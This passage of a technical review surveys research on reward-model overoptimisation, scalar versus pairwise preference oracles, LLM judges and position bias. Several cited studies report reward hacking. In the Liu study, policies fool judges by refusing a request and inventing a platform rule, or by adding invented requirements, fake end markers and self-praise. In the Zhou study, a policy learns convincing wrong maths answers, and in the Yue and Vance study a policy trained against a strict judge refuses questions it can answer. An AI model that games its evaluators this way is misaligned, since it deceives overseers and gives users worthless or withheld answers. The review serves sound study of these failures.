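α − β log d − β = 0, so d* = e^(α/β − 1)

The gold score at the peak is β · d*. It falls back to its starting level at d = e^(α/β), which is e · d*, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. A policy trained past that point has a lower gold score than the initial policy.

The gold score peaked later with larger proxies. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy size, while β fell as the proxy grew. A small change in β can move the peak a long way. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak comes at a KL divergence of about 20 and a gold score of 1.8. If a larger proxy lowers β to 0.35, the peak moves to a KL divergence of about 41 and a gold score of 2.2.

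More data also helped, although proxies of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

At a given KL divergence, a KL penalty raised the proxy's score but left the gold score unchanged, so it worked like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be sensitive to their training settings.

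They offer two explanations for the shape of the curve, and neither depends on the oracle being scalar. The simpler one is that the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent random error, so choosing responses with high proxy scores partly means choosing those with large positive errors. When both parts follow normal distributions with the same variance, only half of any gain in the proxy's score is a gain in the gold score. The gold score then rises more slowly than the proxy's, but it never falls.

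They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike the ones in the training data. Suppose longer answers were always better in the training data. The proxy learns to reward length and keeps doing so beyond the point where extra length improves anything. A pairwise preference model trained on the same data can learn to prefer the longer of two answers, and it would also keep doing so beyond that point.

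Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms, such as DPO (direct preference optimisation), train the policy on recorded human comparisons without first training a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) replaced the gold reward with the policy's win rate against answers from the dataset, as judged by GPT-4. The win rates fit the formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in √KL, which is the best-of-n formula, fit about equally well, so the data don't show which of the two formulas is right. Either can only hold over a limited range of KL divergence, because both eventually fall below zero and a win rate can't.

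This result shows that overoptimisation can occur without a reward model, but not whether it occurs with a pairwise oracle. DPO, unlike a pairwise preference model, still assumes the Bradley–Terry model, and the policy it trains implicitly gives each response a score proportional to log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

### How much can a given number of comparisons teach?

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of data matters, but *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. Under this rule, the most a policy can gain grows roughly like √min{log M, K}, where M is the number of comparisons it learns from and K is the largest KL divergence allowed from the base policy. The smaller of log M and K sets the limit, and increasing the other doesn't help.

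The theory starts with a large collection of possible responses. Each has a true quality drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes any given response relevant with probability p. Annotators compare M pairs, which someone has picked without knowing the qualities. The base policy knows nothing about quality either, so its responses average μ. The improved policy may use the comparisons in any way at all, and its gain Δ over the base policy satisfies

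Δ ≤ σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The proof establishes a separate limit for K and for M:

- **The KL limit.** Very good responses are rare under the base policy, and choosing them often costs KL divergence. A standard inequality gives Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).
- **The data limit.** M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of those are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so the policy can expect no more than μ from those. At best it picks the finest of the 2pM. The highest of N draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean.

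Aouad and colleagues also prove that for a well-chosen set of pairs, some policy's gain grows at this rate, so the bound can't be improved by much.

Extra data raises the ceiling on the gain only slowly, because the ceiling depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If every response is relevant (p = 1), the gain is at most 3.8σ with 600 comparisons and 5.2σ with 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises the ceiling by 37%. The ceiling stops rising beyond a KL divergence of about 7.1 with 600 comparisons and about 13.3 with 300,000. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the KL budget K in step with log(pM), because a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

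The formula explains why quality stops improving, but not why it falls. In the theory, an ideal proxy would assign each response its expected quality given the data. Optimising such a proxy too hard would stop improving quality but would not reduce it on average. Quality falls only if the proxy generalises wrongly from its data, for example by extrapolating a preference for longer answers too far.

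To test the part of the formula that concerns M, Aouad and colleagues used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which has 70 billion parameters, as the gold reward model. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Rather than train policies, they sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts from a fixed model and used the proxy to select among them, either by best-of-N sampling or by giving more weight to responses with higher proxy scores. For each amount of data, they recorded the highest gold reward that any setting achieved.

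Those peaks closely followed a curve of the form a + b√(log M). The curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation (R²) for all three proxy sizes when the labels always agreed with the gold model. Sampling the labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model changed about a third of them and lowered R² to about 95% to 96%.

Linear growth in M and growth in √M fit much worse, with an R² of 57% and 80% respectively for the smallest proxy. A curve in log M without the square root fit about as well as the exact formula for that proxy, but less well for the larger ones. The experiments therefore strongly support slow, logarithmic growth and support the exact formula somewhat less strongly.

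Under the theory's assumptions, the upper bound holds however the developer turns the comparisons into a policy. It therefore applies to game-theoretic training, which fits a pairwise preference model to M comparisons and solves for the Nash equilibrium. Such a method cannot exceed the bound by leaving out the scalar score.

However, the theory assumes that true quality is a scalar, so the gain Δ that it bounds is undefined where people's preferences are cyclic. The experiments also use only proxies with scalar outputs.

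The theory also assumes that learning about one response reveals nothing about the others. But a pretrained language model already encodes a lot about what makes an answer good, and it generalises from one answer to similar ones, so it might do better than the formula allows. An LLM judge may also use information that was not in the M comparisons.

### Scalar and pairwise oracles side by side

Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, come closest to a direct test. They compared five training methods:

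| Method | Oracle | What the policy maximises | Pessimistic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | none, learns from the recorded comparisons | likelihood of the recorded choices | no |
| REINFORCE | scalar reward model | average score | no |
| Nash-EMA | pairwise preference model | win rate against an average of its past versions | no |
| PRPO | scalar reward model, with scores converted to win probabilities | win rate against an average of its past versions | yes |
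| P3O | pairwise preference model | win rate against an average of its past versions | yes |

All five also include a KL penalty. PRPO and P3O, the paper's own methods, keep adjusting the oracle against the policy during training.

The methods were tested on two tasks. The first was summarising Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, with a 770-million-parameter policy and 3-billion-parameter oracles built on T5-XL. The second was acting as a helpful assistant in conversations from an Anthropic dataset, with 8-billion-parameter policies and oracles built on Google's PaLM models. On each task, the scalar reward model and the pairwise preference model were the same size and were trained on the same human comparisons.

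To track quality, Gupta and colleagues saved the policy every 500 steps and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general-purpose Google model from 2024, to compare the saved policy's answers with the reference policy's. Gemini compared each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time. Every curve starts at a win rate of 50% because the policy starts out identical to the reference policy.

All five methods kept improving according to the training oracles, and REINFORCE appeared to do better than the two pessimistic methods. The ranking changed when Gemini judged the outputs. P3O and PRPO climbed quickly to a high win rate and stayed there, while the other methods generally levelled off lower and DPO's win rate dropped substantially as training went on. Overoptimisation was clearest for REINFORCE on summarisation with a KL weight of 0.01 or 0.001, where the policy won almost every comparison with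 the reference policy according to its own reward model while its win rate according to Gemini fell steadily.

On summarisation, Nash-EMA, like REINFORCE, levelled off below P3O and PRPO. It kept improving according to its preference model, so this counts as overoptimisation, though in the milder form in which quality stalls. This suggests that using a pairwise oracle and a game does not prevent overoptimisation.

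The curves may also make all the methods look better than they are. Gupta and colleagues chose each method's KL weight by how well its policy scored with Gemini as the judge, which a developer without such a judge could not do. On summarisation, DPO did best with a weight of 1.0 and REINFORCE with 0.1. That leaves Nash-EMA with 0.01, the only other value marked as a final choice. At that weight, the penalty lets the odds change by a factor of up to e^100, which is far too loose a limit to matter.

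### Why the helpfulness result is contested

On the helpfulness task, Nash-EMA's win rate over the reference policy was similar to those of the pessimistic methods. In direct comparisons, P3O and PRPO beat every baseline except Nash-EMA. Taken at face value, these results suggest that training against a pairwise preference model without any pessimism can work as well as the more elaborate methods.

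Gupta and colleagues dispute that reading. They point out that Nash-EMA's answers were much longer than P3O's and often came as lists, and that Gemini, like the preference model, favoured such answers. For example, in a sample conversation they describe as cherry-picked, a user asks about the world's biggest lake, wants to see photos of it, and ends by thanking the assistant. P3O's policy replies that the user is welcome, while Nash-EMA's ignores the thanks and writes a paragraph about the Caspian Sea.

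They then reran the comparison, instructing Gemini instead to prefer helpful but not overly verbose answers. The win rates of P3O and PRPO against Nash-EMA rose sharply.

This supports their explanation, but it also shows how much the ranking depends on the instruction. The original helpfulness prompt asked only which response was more helpful, while the summarisation prompt described Gemini as an expert who prefers "very short and high quality summaries". Nash-EMA did well when the judge was free to prefer long answers and badly when it was told to prefer short ones, so part of its deficit on summarisation may come from the instruction. P3O and PRPO do well under all three prompts, which is better evidence in their favour than any single result.

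Gemini is also a weaker stand-in for the truth than the gold model used by Gao and colleagues. Their gold model labelled the training data, so any disagreement between it and the proxy was the proxy's error. Gupta and colleagues trained their oracles on human choices but evaluated with Gemini, so when an oracle and Gemini disagree, either may have mispredicted what people prefer. If the human raters really liked longer answers, a policy that writes them is partly matching the raters' preferences.

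### Separating the oracle from the game

REINFORCE and Nash-EMA use different oracles, and only Nash-EMA plays against an opponent. If one does better, the reason could be the pairwise model or the game.

PRPO and P3O are easier to compare because they use the same kind of game and the same kind of pessimism. They differ in their oracles: PRPO's scores responses one at a time, while P3O's compares them in pairs. P3O reached higher final quality, which Gupta and colleagues read as an advantage of general preference models. They may be right, but neither method's win rate declined with longer training, so the comparison doesn't show which oracle would have been overoptimised first without the pessimism.

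Settling the question would require curves like those of Gao and colleagues, which plot gold score against KL divergence, for both a scalar reward model and a pairwise preference model of equal size. None of these four studies includes such curves. Gupta and colleagues plot Gemini's verdicts and the KL divergence separately against training steps. Even a rough reconstruction of the curves is difficult, because the paper contradicts itself about the divergences. According to the main text, REINFORCE stayed closer to the reference policy on summarisation than P3O and PRPO did, but according to the chart's caption, the pessimistic methods stayed closer.

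The missing experiment could use a gold model to label all the training data, and it would be worth running with two kinds of gold model. If the gold preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the experiment would compare only how the scalar and pairwise models handle estimation errors. If the gold preferences are cyclic, the scalar model would also make errors because it cannot represent cycles, so the pairwise model should have an advantage.

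From the same comparisons and the same pretrained network, the experimenters would train a scalar proxy and a pairwise one, at several sizes and with several amounts of data. They would then train policies in three ways:

- against the scalar proxy, maximising the average score
- against the scalar proxy in self-play, with score differences converted to win probabilities
- against the pairwise proxy in self-play

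A difference between the first two would come from the game, and a difference between the last two would come from the oracle. The runs would have to continue well past the peak, and some should have no KL penalty, since a penalty could stop the policy before the fall appears.

KL divergence alone would not be a fair horizontal axis. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same result, and they advise against using it to compare algorithms. Plotting the gold score against the proxy score made the two methods look much more alike. For self-play, the equivalent of the proxy score would be the policy's win rate over the reference policy according to the oracle, because its win rate against itself is always one half.

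To save compute, the experimenters could skip policy training, as Aouad and colleagues did, and solve the fixed-point equation for the KL-regularised equilibrium on a fixed pool of sampled responses. With 1,000 responses to a prompt, the pairwise model would have to judge 499,500 pairs, while the scalar model would need only 1,000 scores. A policy that only reweights those responses can reach a KL divergence of at most log 1,000, or about 6.9, from equal weights. If the pairwise model's peak lies beyond that, only a real training run would find it.

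## What happens when the oracle is a language model acting as judge?

Policies also exploit LLM judges, including pairwise ones. The most direct evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who trained policies against judges that grade one answer at a time and against judges that compare two, with gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge for both. When the training judge gave its verdict immediately, the policy soon scored worse with the gold judge. When the training judge reasoned first, the gold judge rated the policy very highly, but the policy earned those ratings by deceiving both judges.

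### Grading one answer at a time

Most of the experiment used single-answer judges, which take less compute to run. The gold judge scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce the scores. The non-reasoning judges learned to output a score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, a step called distillation, and were then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the gold judge's. Each judge then supplied the reward for training three small language models with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps.

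Most policies trained against non-reasoning judges eventually got the top score of 9 from their own judge, but their scores from the gold judge rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, much as larger proxies did in Gao and colleagues' work, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it. A KL penalty did not prevent it either, at any of four weights from 0.001 to 0.1.

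With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold judge's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The answers showed why the rise sped up. In one example, a user asked for an essay of at least 350 words on personal habits. The policy, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, refused and blamed a platform rule. It then marked its answer as finished, added a note praising the refusal, and invented the text of a rule banning exactly this request. The gold judge treated the rule as real in its reasoning and scored the answer 9. The policy did the same thing throughout the 100 answers that Liu and colleagues inspected.

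The judge's instructions already said to give very poor marks to answers crafted to score well. Liu and colleagues reworded them several times to target this trick, but the gold judge still missed it. A gold judge is supposed to reflect what people want, and people who ask for an essay don't want a refusal with a made-up excuse. The gold judge's marks alone would have suggested that training had worked.

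### Comparing two answers

For the pairwise version, Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B against their two fine-tuned Qwen3-8B judges. These agreed with the gold judge on 90.0% of test pairs without reasoning and 94.8% with it. Each judge had to pick a winner and was instructed to ignore the order of the answers. The win-rate reward was computed within groups of eight answers from the policy.

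Training took roughly six times as long as with a single-answer judge, so Liu and colleagues tried only one policy and one size of judge. Their results are therefore less thoroughly replicated than those for single answers.

They followed the same pattern, though. In comparisons with GPT-4o's answers, the policy trained against the non-reasoning judge showed severe reward hacking, doing well with its own judge but badly with the gold judge. The policy trained against the reasoning judge did well with both.

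It also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark in which another LLM judge, here GPT-4.1, compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The benchmark has two parts, with 250 creative writing requests in one and 500 hard prompts, such as software engineering and maths problems, in the other. The table gives win rates after the benchmark's correction for style.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
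|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI, 2025) | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained against the pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained against a single-answer reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |

Without the correction, the pairwise policy won 99.2% and 97.2% of its comparisons, more than any other model listed. This 8-billion-parameter model did not become as good as o3 in one training run, and Liu and colleagues attribute its scores to deceptive output. If a benchmark's judge has the same weakness as the training judge, a high score can't show that training worked.

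The pairwise policy's answers often contained many false signals that the text had ended, repeated self-praise, and a restatement of the user's request with extra requirements that the user had never made but the answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to mistake these requirements for the user's own and prefer the answer that satisfied them.

The invented requirements work especially well when the judge compares two answers, because they make the policy's answer look complete and its rival look as if it had ignored part of the request. A judge scoring a single answer could also be misled, but only into thinking that answer more complete than it is.

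The pairwise policy did much better on the hard prompts than the single-answer policy, at 86.2% against 39.1%, but the reason is less clear. Arena-Hard is itself a pairwise contest, so a policy trained to win such contests starts with an advantage. The judges also differed in size, with 8 billion parameters for the pairwise policy and 4 billion for the single-answer one. The pressure to exploit the judge may also last longer in a pairwise game. A single-answer policy that always gets 9 out of 9 has nothing more to gain, whereas in a group of eight answers some always beat others. If all eight contain the trick, the reward goes to the ones that use it most effectively.

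### Why accuracy did not predict robustness

Judges that agreed with the gold judge to a similar degree produced very different policies. The table lists six single-answer judges from the experiment. It gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Rubrics are lists of criteria that the gold judge wrote for each prompt.

| Judge | Agreement | Policy's marks from the gold judge |
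|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | similar reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, without distillation | 86.0 | similar reward hacking |
| 8B, medium-length reasoning, distilled | 86.0 | moderate, below the two judges that follow |
| 4B, long reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | kept rising |
| 8B, long reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | kept rising |

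Training with the judge that had the highest agreement, 89.7, led to reward hacking that the gold judge could detect. The 4-billion-parameter judge had the lowest agreement, 85.9, but the gold judge's scores for the policies trained with it kept rising.

One reason is that Liu and colleagues measured agreement on ordinary answers. Their 738 test examples came from the same source as the training data, which consisted of answers by other language models. Nothing suggests that these answers included invented rules or requirements, so the test could not show how a judge would react to them.

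Another reason is that an average error rate does not distinguish random mistakes from consistent ones. If the judges were as accurate during training as they were when tested, the non-reasoning pairwise judge, at 90.0%, would get about 2.8 of the 28 comparisons in each group wrong, and the reasoning judge about 1.5. Random mistakes help an answer as often as they hurt it, so over thousands of prompts they mostly cancel. A consistent mistake rewards the same feature every time, so training makes that feature more common, and the judge's accuracy on the policy's new answers can fall far below 90%.

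The measure also counts agreement with the gold judge as correct, even where the gold judge is wrong. Liu and colleagues found that distillation was important and conclude that a judge may need supervision of its reasoning as well as its verdicts. But distillation may have mattered because it also taught the small judge gpt-oss-120b's mistakes, so that whatever fooled the small judge also fooled the large one. Without distillation, the policies found tricks that worked only on their own judge, and the gold judge's scores fell. Shared mistakes can't be the whole explanation, because the trained policies also fooled GPT-4.1, which was not the source of the distilled reasoning.

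### When the model judges its own answers

In mathematics, a program can check whether an answer is right, so an experiment doesn't need a gold judge that might be fooled. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) trained Qwen3 models on their own verdicts about answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The paper calls this self-play because one model writes the answers and judges them. The model judges one answer at a time, without seeing the correct solution.

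In each round the model wrote four answers to each of 128 problems and accepted or rejected each one. Zhou then paired accepted answers with rejected ones and trained the model with DPO to prefer the accepted ones. The policy update therefore resembles training with a pairwise oracle, but the model judged each answer individually instead of comparing two.

The 4-billion-parameter model accepted 72% of its own answers at the start of training and 94% at the end, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Zhou had told the model to answer without working through the problem, to keep accuracy low and leave room for the judge to be fooled.

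The gap between the pass rate and true accuracy has a simple limit. If a share a of the answers is correct, the judge accepts a share f of the wrong ones, and it rejects a share m of the correct ones, then

pass rate − a = (1 − a) · f − a · m ≤ 1 − a

The most a policy can gain from convincing errors is the share of its answers that are wrong. With a starting accuracy of 0.209, the limit was 0.791, and the gain reached 0.735 in training. When the model was allowed to reason, its accuracy was 0.836 and the gain was only 0.086. This kind of exploitation is therefore worst on problems the policy can't yet solve, where training would be most useful.

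When Zhou replaced the judge's verdict with the true answer and left everything else the same, the pass rate did not inflate and accuracy rose slightly, so the verdicts caused the inflation. The wrong answers also became more convincing to judges not used in training. Google's Gemma-3-12B accepted 76% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 92% afterwards, and for Qwen3-14B the share rose from 57% to 77%. Requiring three judges from different companies to agree still let through 55% of the wrong answers. Training against all three at once raised the share they jointly accepted from 41% to 73%.

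The outcome varies between runs. Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, and the pass rate inflated in three of five runs, with no sign of inflation in the other two.

The judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before judging the candidate's. With the candidate's answer visible, this requirement led it to accept 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was only told to recompute the solution. Zhou then trained a policy with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the candidate's answer and accepted only answers that matched its own. This judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs.

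Having the judge write its own answer first works only if the judge can solve the problem. On programming tasks, it made a judge with 1.7 billion parameters slightly easier to fool, though it improved larger judges. It also requires answers that can be checked for a match, which essays and most requests to an assistant don't have. The Arena-Hard instructions for hard prompts already tell the judge to write its own answer before comparing the two responses, and the policy of Liu and colleagues still won 86.2% of those comparisons.

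A pairwise judge would have one disadvantage compared with Zhou's, which is that it can't reject both answers. If a policy is right 20% of the time, at least 64% of random pairs of its answers to the same problem contain two wrong ones. The judge still has to choose one, and it can't use the correctness of the final answer to decide. In at least 17% of groups of eight, every answer is wrong, and the most convincing one still gets the full win-rate reward.

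### How fast exploitation happens, and how far it goes

Three studies from late 2026 examine what determines how exploitation develops. All three use judges that grade single answers, so they are not direct evidence about pairwise oracles.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) compares two explanations of how fast a policy learns to hack its judge. The first is that the speed depends on how much more capable the judge is than the policy, and the second is that it depends on the judge alone. Earlier work on debate training supports the first, since it found that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. Wang trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K against eight judges with up to 8 billion, in 12 combinations of policy and judge. The judges were not shown correct solutions and answered only yes or no.

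Wang measured a judge's starting ability by its AUC, the probability that it gives a random correct answer a higher score than a random wrong one. The fooled fraction measures how far training moved the judge's error rate from its initial value towards 100%, where the judge accepts every wrong answer. The table shows five judges paired with the smaller policy.

| Judge | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted, before and late in training | Fooled fraction | Steps to a fooled fraction of 0.3 |
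|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.74 | 45% → 99% | 0.98 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.84 | 27% → 86% | 0.82 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.89 | 16% → 47% | 0.37 | 49 |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 0.84 | 28% → 76% | 0.67 | 23 |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 0.83 | 27% → 89% | 0.85 | 17 |

Judges with higher AUC tended to be fooled less, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between AUC and the fooled fraction across all 12 combinations. Within each family, the larger judge was fooled less, but judges of similar size from different families differed a great deal.

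The evidence on speed is weaker. The 0.5B policy with the 3B judge had a larger capability gap than the 1.5B policy with the 7B judge, so under the gap explanation it should have taken at least as long to fool its judge. But it reached a fooled fraction of one half about 3.5 times sooner. A second pair of combinations also went against the gap explanation, but 12 combinations were too few to distinguish the two explanations statistically. Wang also used only one judge smaller than its policy, and the two solved maths problems about equally well, so the study did not test a clearly weaker judge.

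The wrong answers that the judges accepted contained ordinary mistakes. In one, which the 7B judge accepted, the policy worked through a problem about drawings correctly until the last line, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. Average accuracy on test problems never rose by more than four percentage points for any combination of policy and judge. Rewarding correct answers instead of the judge's approval raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points but had no clear effect on the smaller one, so the judge can explain the lack of progress only for the larger policy.

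### Which weaknesses a policy finds

A judge can have many weaknesses, and a policy can only be rewarded for the ones it stumbles on. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turn this into a prediction. For each kind of worthless answer, such as a lone punctuation mark or a bare claim to be correct, they multiply how often the starting policy produces it by how often the judge accepts it. With N answers per training step,

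exposure = N × (share of answers of this kind) × (share of those the judge accepts)

With 256 answers per step, a trick that appears in 4% of answers and fools the judge half the time is rewarded about 5 times per step. A trick that appears in 0.3% of answers and fools the judge 90% of the time is rewarded about 0.7 times per step. The first should become the dominant trick, even though the judge is more vulnerable to the second.

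Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model against seven judges, which saw the correct answer alongside the model's. Twelve of the 36 main runs ended in exploitation, and in all twelve the first trick to spread was the one with the highest exposure. The trick that the judge accepted most often spread first in only six of them. Tricks usually began to spread after earning a few hundred rewards, so those with higher exposure also started earlier.

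The judge's ordinary accuracy predicted exploitation poorly here too. Ranking tricks by accuracy placed exploited ones above unexploited ones only 38% of the time, compared with 97% for exposure and 50% for guessing. One judge was more accurate than the model it was built from (0.979 against 0.933), yet policies exploited the judge in all three runs on hard problems and exploited that model in only one.

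Before these runs, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, about a quarter of which they had replaced with tricks, because the original policy produced one of the tricks in only 19 of 174,760 answers. In six further runs they used only two tricks, which made up 3% to 3.8% of the data, and the one with the higher exposure still spread first every time. Three control runs of 300 training steps, with no tricks in the fine-tuning data, showed no exploitation. Longer runs might still show it, since the policies of Liu and colleagues took 700 to 1,000 steps to find their best trick, as one would expect of a trick that the policy rarely produces at first.

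Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems. GRPO rewards an answer relative to its group, and if the judge accepts a share q of eight answers, each accepted answer gets a normalised reward of

√( 7(1 − q) / (8q) )

The vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the answers on hard problems, which gives roughly 1.9, and nearly two-thirds on easy ones, which gives about 0.7. A successful trick therefore moved the policy much more when few other answers succeeded.

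A win-rate reward would change this. The group average is always one half, so if the verdicts rank the answers consistently, an answer that beats all seven rivals gets about 1.43 under the same normalisation, however easy the problem is. Difficulty would matter differently, because on an easy problem the trick has to beat correct answers. How often the policy produces the trick and how far its win rate exceeds one half would then predict its spread. The three studies don't test this version of the prediction.

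### What the policy inherits

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, study which of a judge's mistakes carry over to questions outside the training data. Over 814 runs with many kinds of grader, they trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5.

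The effect of judges' mistakes about individual answers mostly did not carry over to new questions, because the policy had memorised the rewarded answers. On training questions, judges rewarded their own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points.

A judge's mistakes about one kind of question spread widely to the trained model's answers to other questions of that kind. One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers in the training data about capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire. After training, Llama-3.1-8B refused to answer 98% of the new questions of this kind that it had previously got right, but it still named the capitals of present-day countries. It still knew most of the capitals it refused to name. When Yue and Vance prevented it from saying "I don't know", it answered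 94% of the refused questions correctly.

To test whether the 12 verdicts were responsible, the researchers changed only those verdicts in the training data. With a grader that accepted as many answers overall as an answer key would, the share of capitals refused rose from 5% when it accepted all 12 to 90% when it rejected them. The policies also became stricter than the judges that trained them. At the strictest setting, Llama refused 62% to 95% of the former capitals that its own judge would have accepted.

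The problem didn't show up in accuracy or the overall refusal rate, and a majority vote of five judges didn't solve it, because the judges were uncertain in the same cases. The experiments covered only short factual answers, and an attempt to find the same effect in a different task was inconclusive.

A pairwise judge compares two answers to the same question, so any doubt it has about that kind of question should apply to both and cancel out. The doubt would still matter if one answer were a refusal and the judge preferred refusals to answers it doubted. Preferences about form wouldn't cancel, since two answers to any question can differ in form. Yue and Vance found that these preferences also spread easily to new questions. In all eight of their runs, a grader that rewarded long answers made the policy write longer answers to questions it hadn't been trained on.

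## What errors come from showing the judge two answers at once?

When a judge compares two answers, their order alone can change its verdict. This position bias can't occur when a judge grades one answer at a time. Comparing answers also makes many judges more sensitive to style, which is the more serious problem because a policy can learn a style. A policy can't control where its answer appears, so position bias mainly makes the training signal coarser and noisier.

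### How large position bias is

LLM judges can favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues, in the paper that introduced the MT-Bench benchmark, and Peiyi Wang and colleagues both described this position bias in 2023. Researchers usually measure it with the flip rate, the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the two answers swap places. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) puts the flip rates in earlier studies at 25% to 50%.

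Their own tests, from March and April 2026, gave lower figures. The median judge flipped on 9% of pairs from MT-Bench and on 17% of pairs from JudgeBench, a harder benchmark on which one answer is objectively correct. They also measured how far one slot's share of wins was from 50% for 21 judges on MT-Bench. Since they showed every pair in both orders, an unbiased judge would pick each slot equally often.

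| Judge | Distance from 50%, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 |

Qwen 3 8B had the largest position bias of all 21 models, picking one slot about 69% of the time. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the same model to make their pairwise judges, which may have changed the bias. Repeating a question doesn't reveal the bias, because Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts every time, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992 out of 1.

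Small values in the table deserve some caution because MT-Bench allows ties. If a judge had no preference for either slot but called 10% of pairs ties, it would pick the first answer 45% of the time, which looks like a bias of 5 points if the ties stay in the count. Ties probably affected the figures in this way. A pair that keeps its winner when the order changes gives each slot one win, so only flipped pairs can favor one slot overall. If every verdict named a winner, the flip rate would be at least twice the bias, but Llama 3.3 70B had a bias of 5.7 points and a flip rate of only 7.7%.

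Norman and colleagues also switched off the built-in reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, so the figures may not apply to those models in normal use.

Position bias varies with the comparison as well as the judge. It is strongest when the two answers are close in quality, according to Pan, Liang and Lin's survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). In the 2026 tests, harder questions had mixed effects. GPT-4o-mini's flip rate rose from 12.7% on MT-Bench to 38.0% on JudgeBench, while the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell by about two-fifths. The bias also varies by task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a bias of only 4.1 points on MT-Bench, but Zhang, Meng and colleagues found in *BayesJudge* (2026) that it strongly favoured the second of two summaries.

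A judge flips more often when the two answers are close in quality, as they mostly are in self-play. Its flip rate in training could therefore be well above its flip rate on a benchmark, where the answers usually come from different models.

### What an offset does to the game

Let J(y, y′) be the probability of winning that the judge gives to y when y comes first and y′ second. Suppose the judge is accurate except that it adds b to whichever answer comes first:

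J(y, y′) = P(y ≻ y′) + b

When y comes second, its probability of winning is 1 − J(y′, y), which equals P(y ≻ y′) − b. This probability differs by 2b between the two orders, and an answer compared with itself wins from the first position with probability ½ + b instead of ½. This violates the symmetry condition, so self-play is no longer guaranteed to solve the intended game.

If the policy's answer always came first, an offset b that was the same for every pair would do little harm, because adding b to every payoff doesn't change the equilibrium. Real offsets can't be constant, because a probability can't exceed 1 and the bias is larger for close pairs.

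Averaging the two orders gives

½ · [ J(y, y′) + 1 − J(y′, y) ] = ½ · [ (P + b) + (P − b) ] = P

The offset cancels exactly, and nobody needs to know its size. This works when the judge returns probabilities. Many judges return only a winner, and then the averaging loses information. Take b = 0.1 and a judge that names whichever answer has the higher probability:

| True preference for y | y shown first | y shown second | Average of the probabilities | Average of the verdicts |
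|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.65, y wins | 0.45, y loses | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| 0.65 | 0.75, y wins | 0.55, y wins | 0.65 | 1 |

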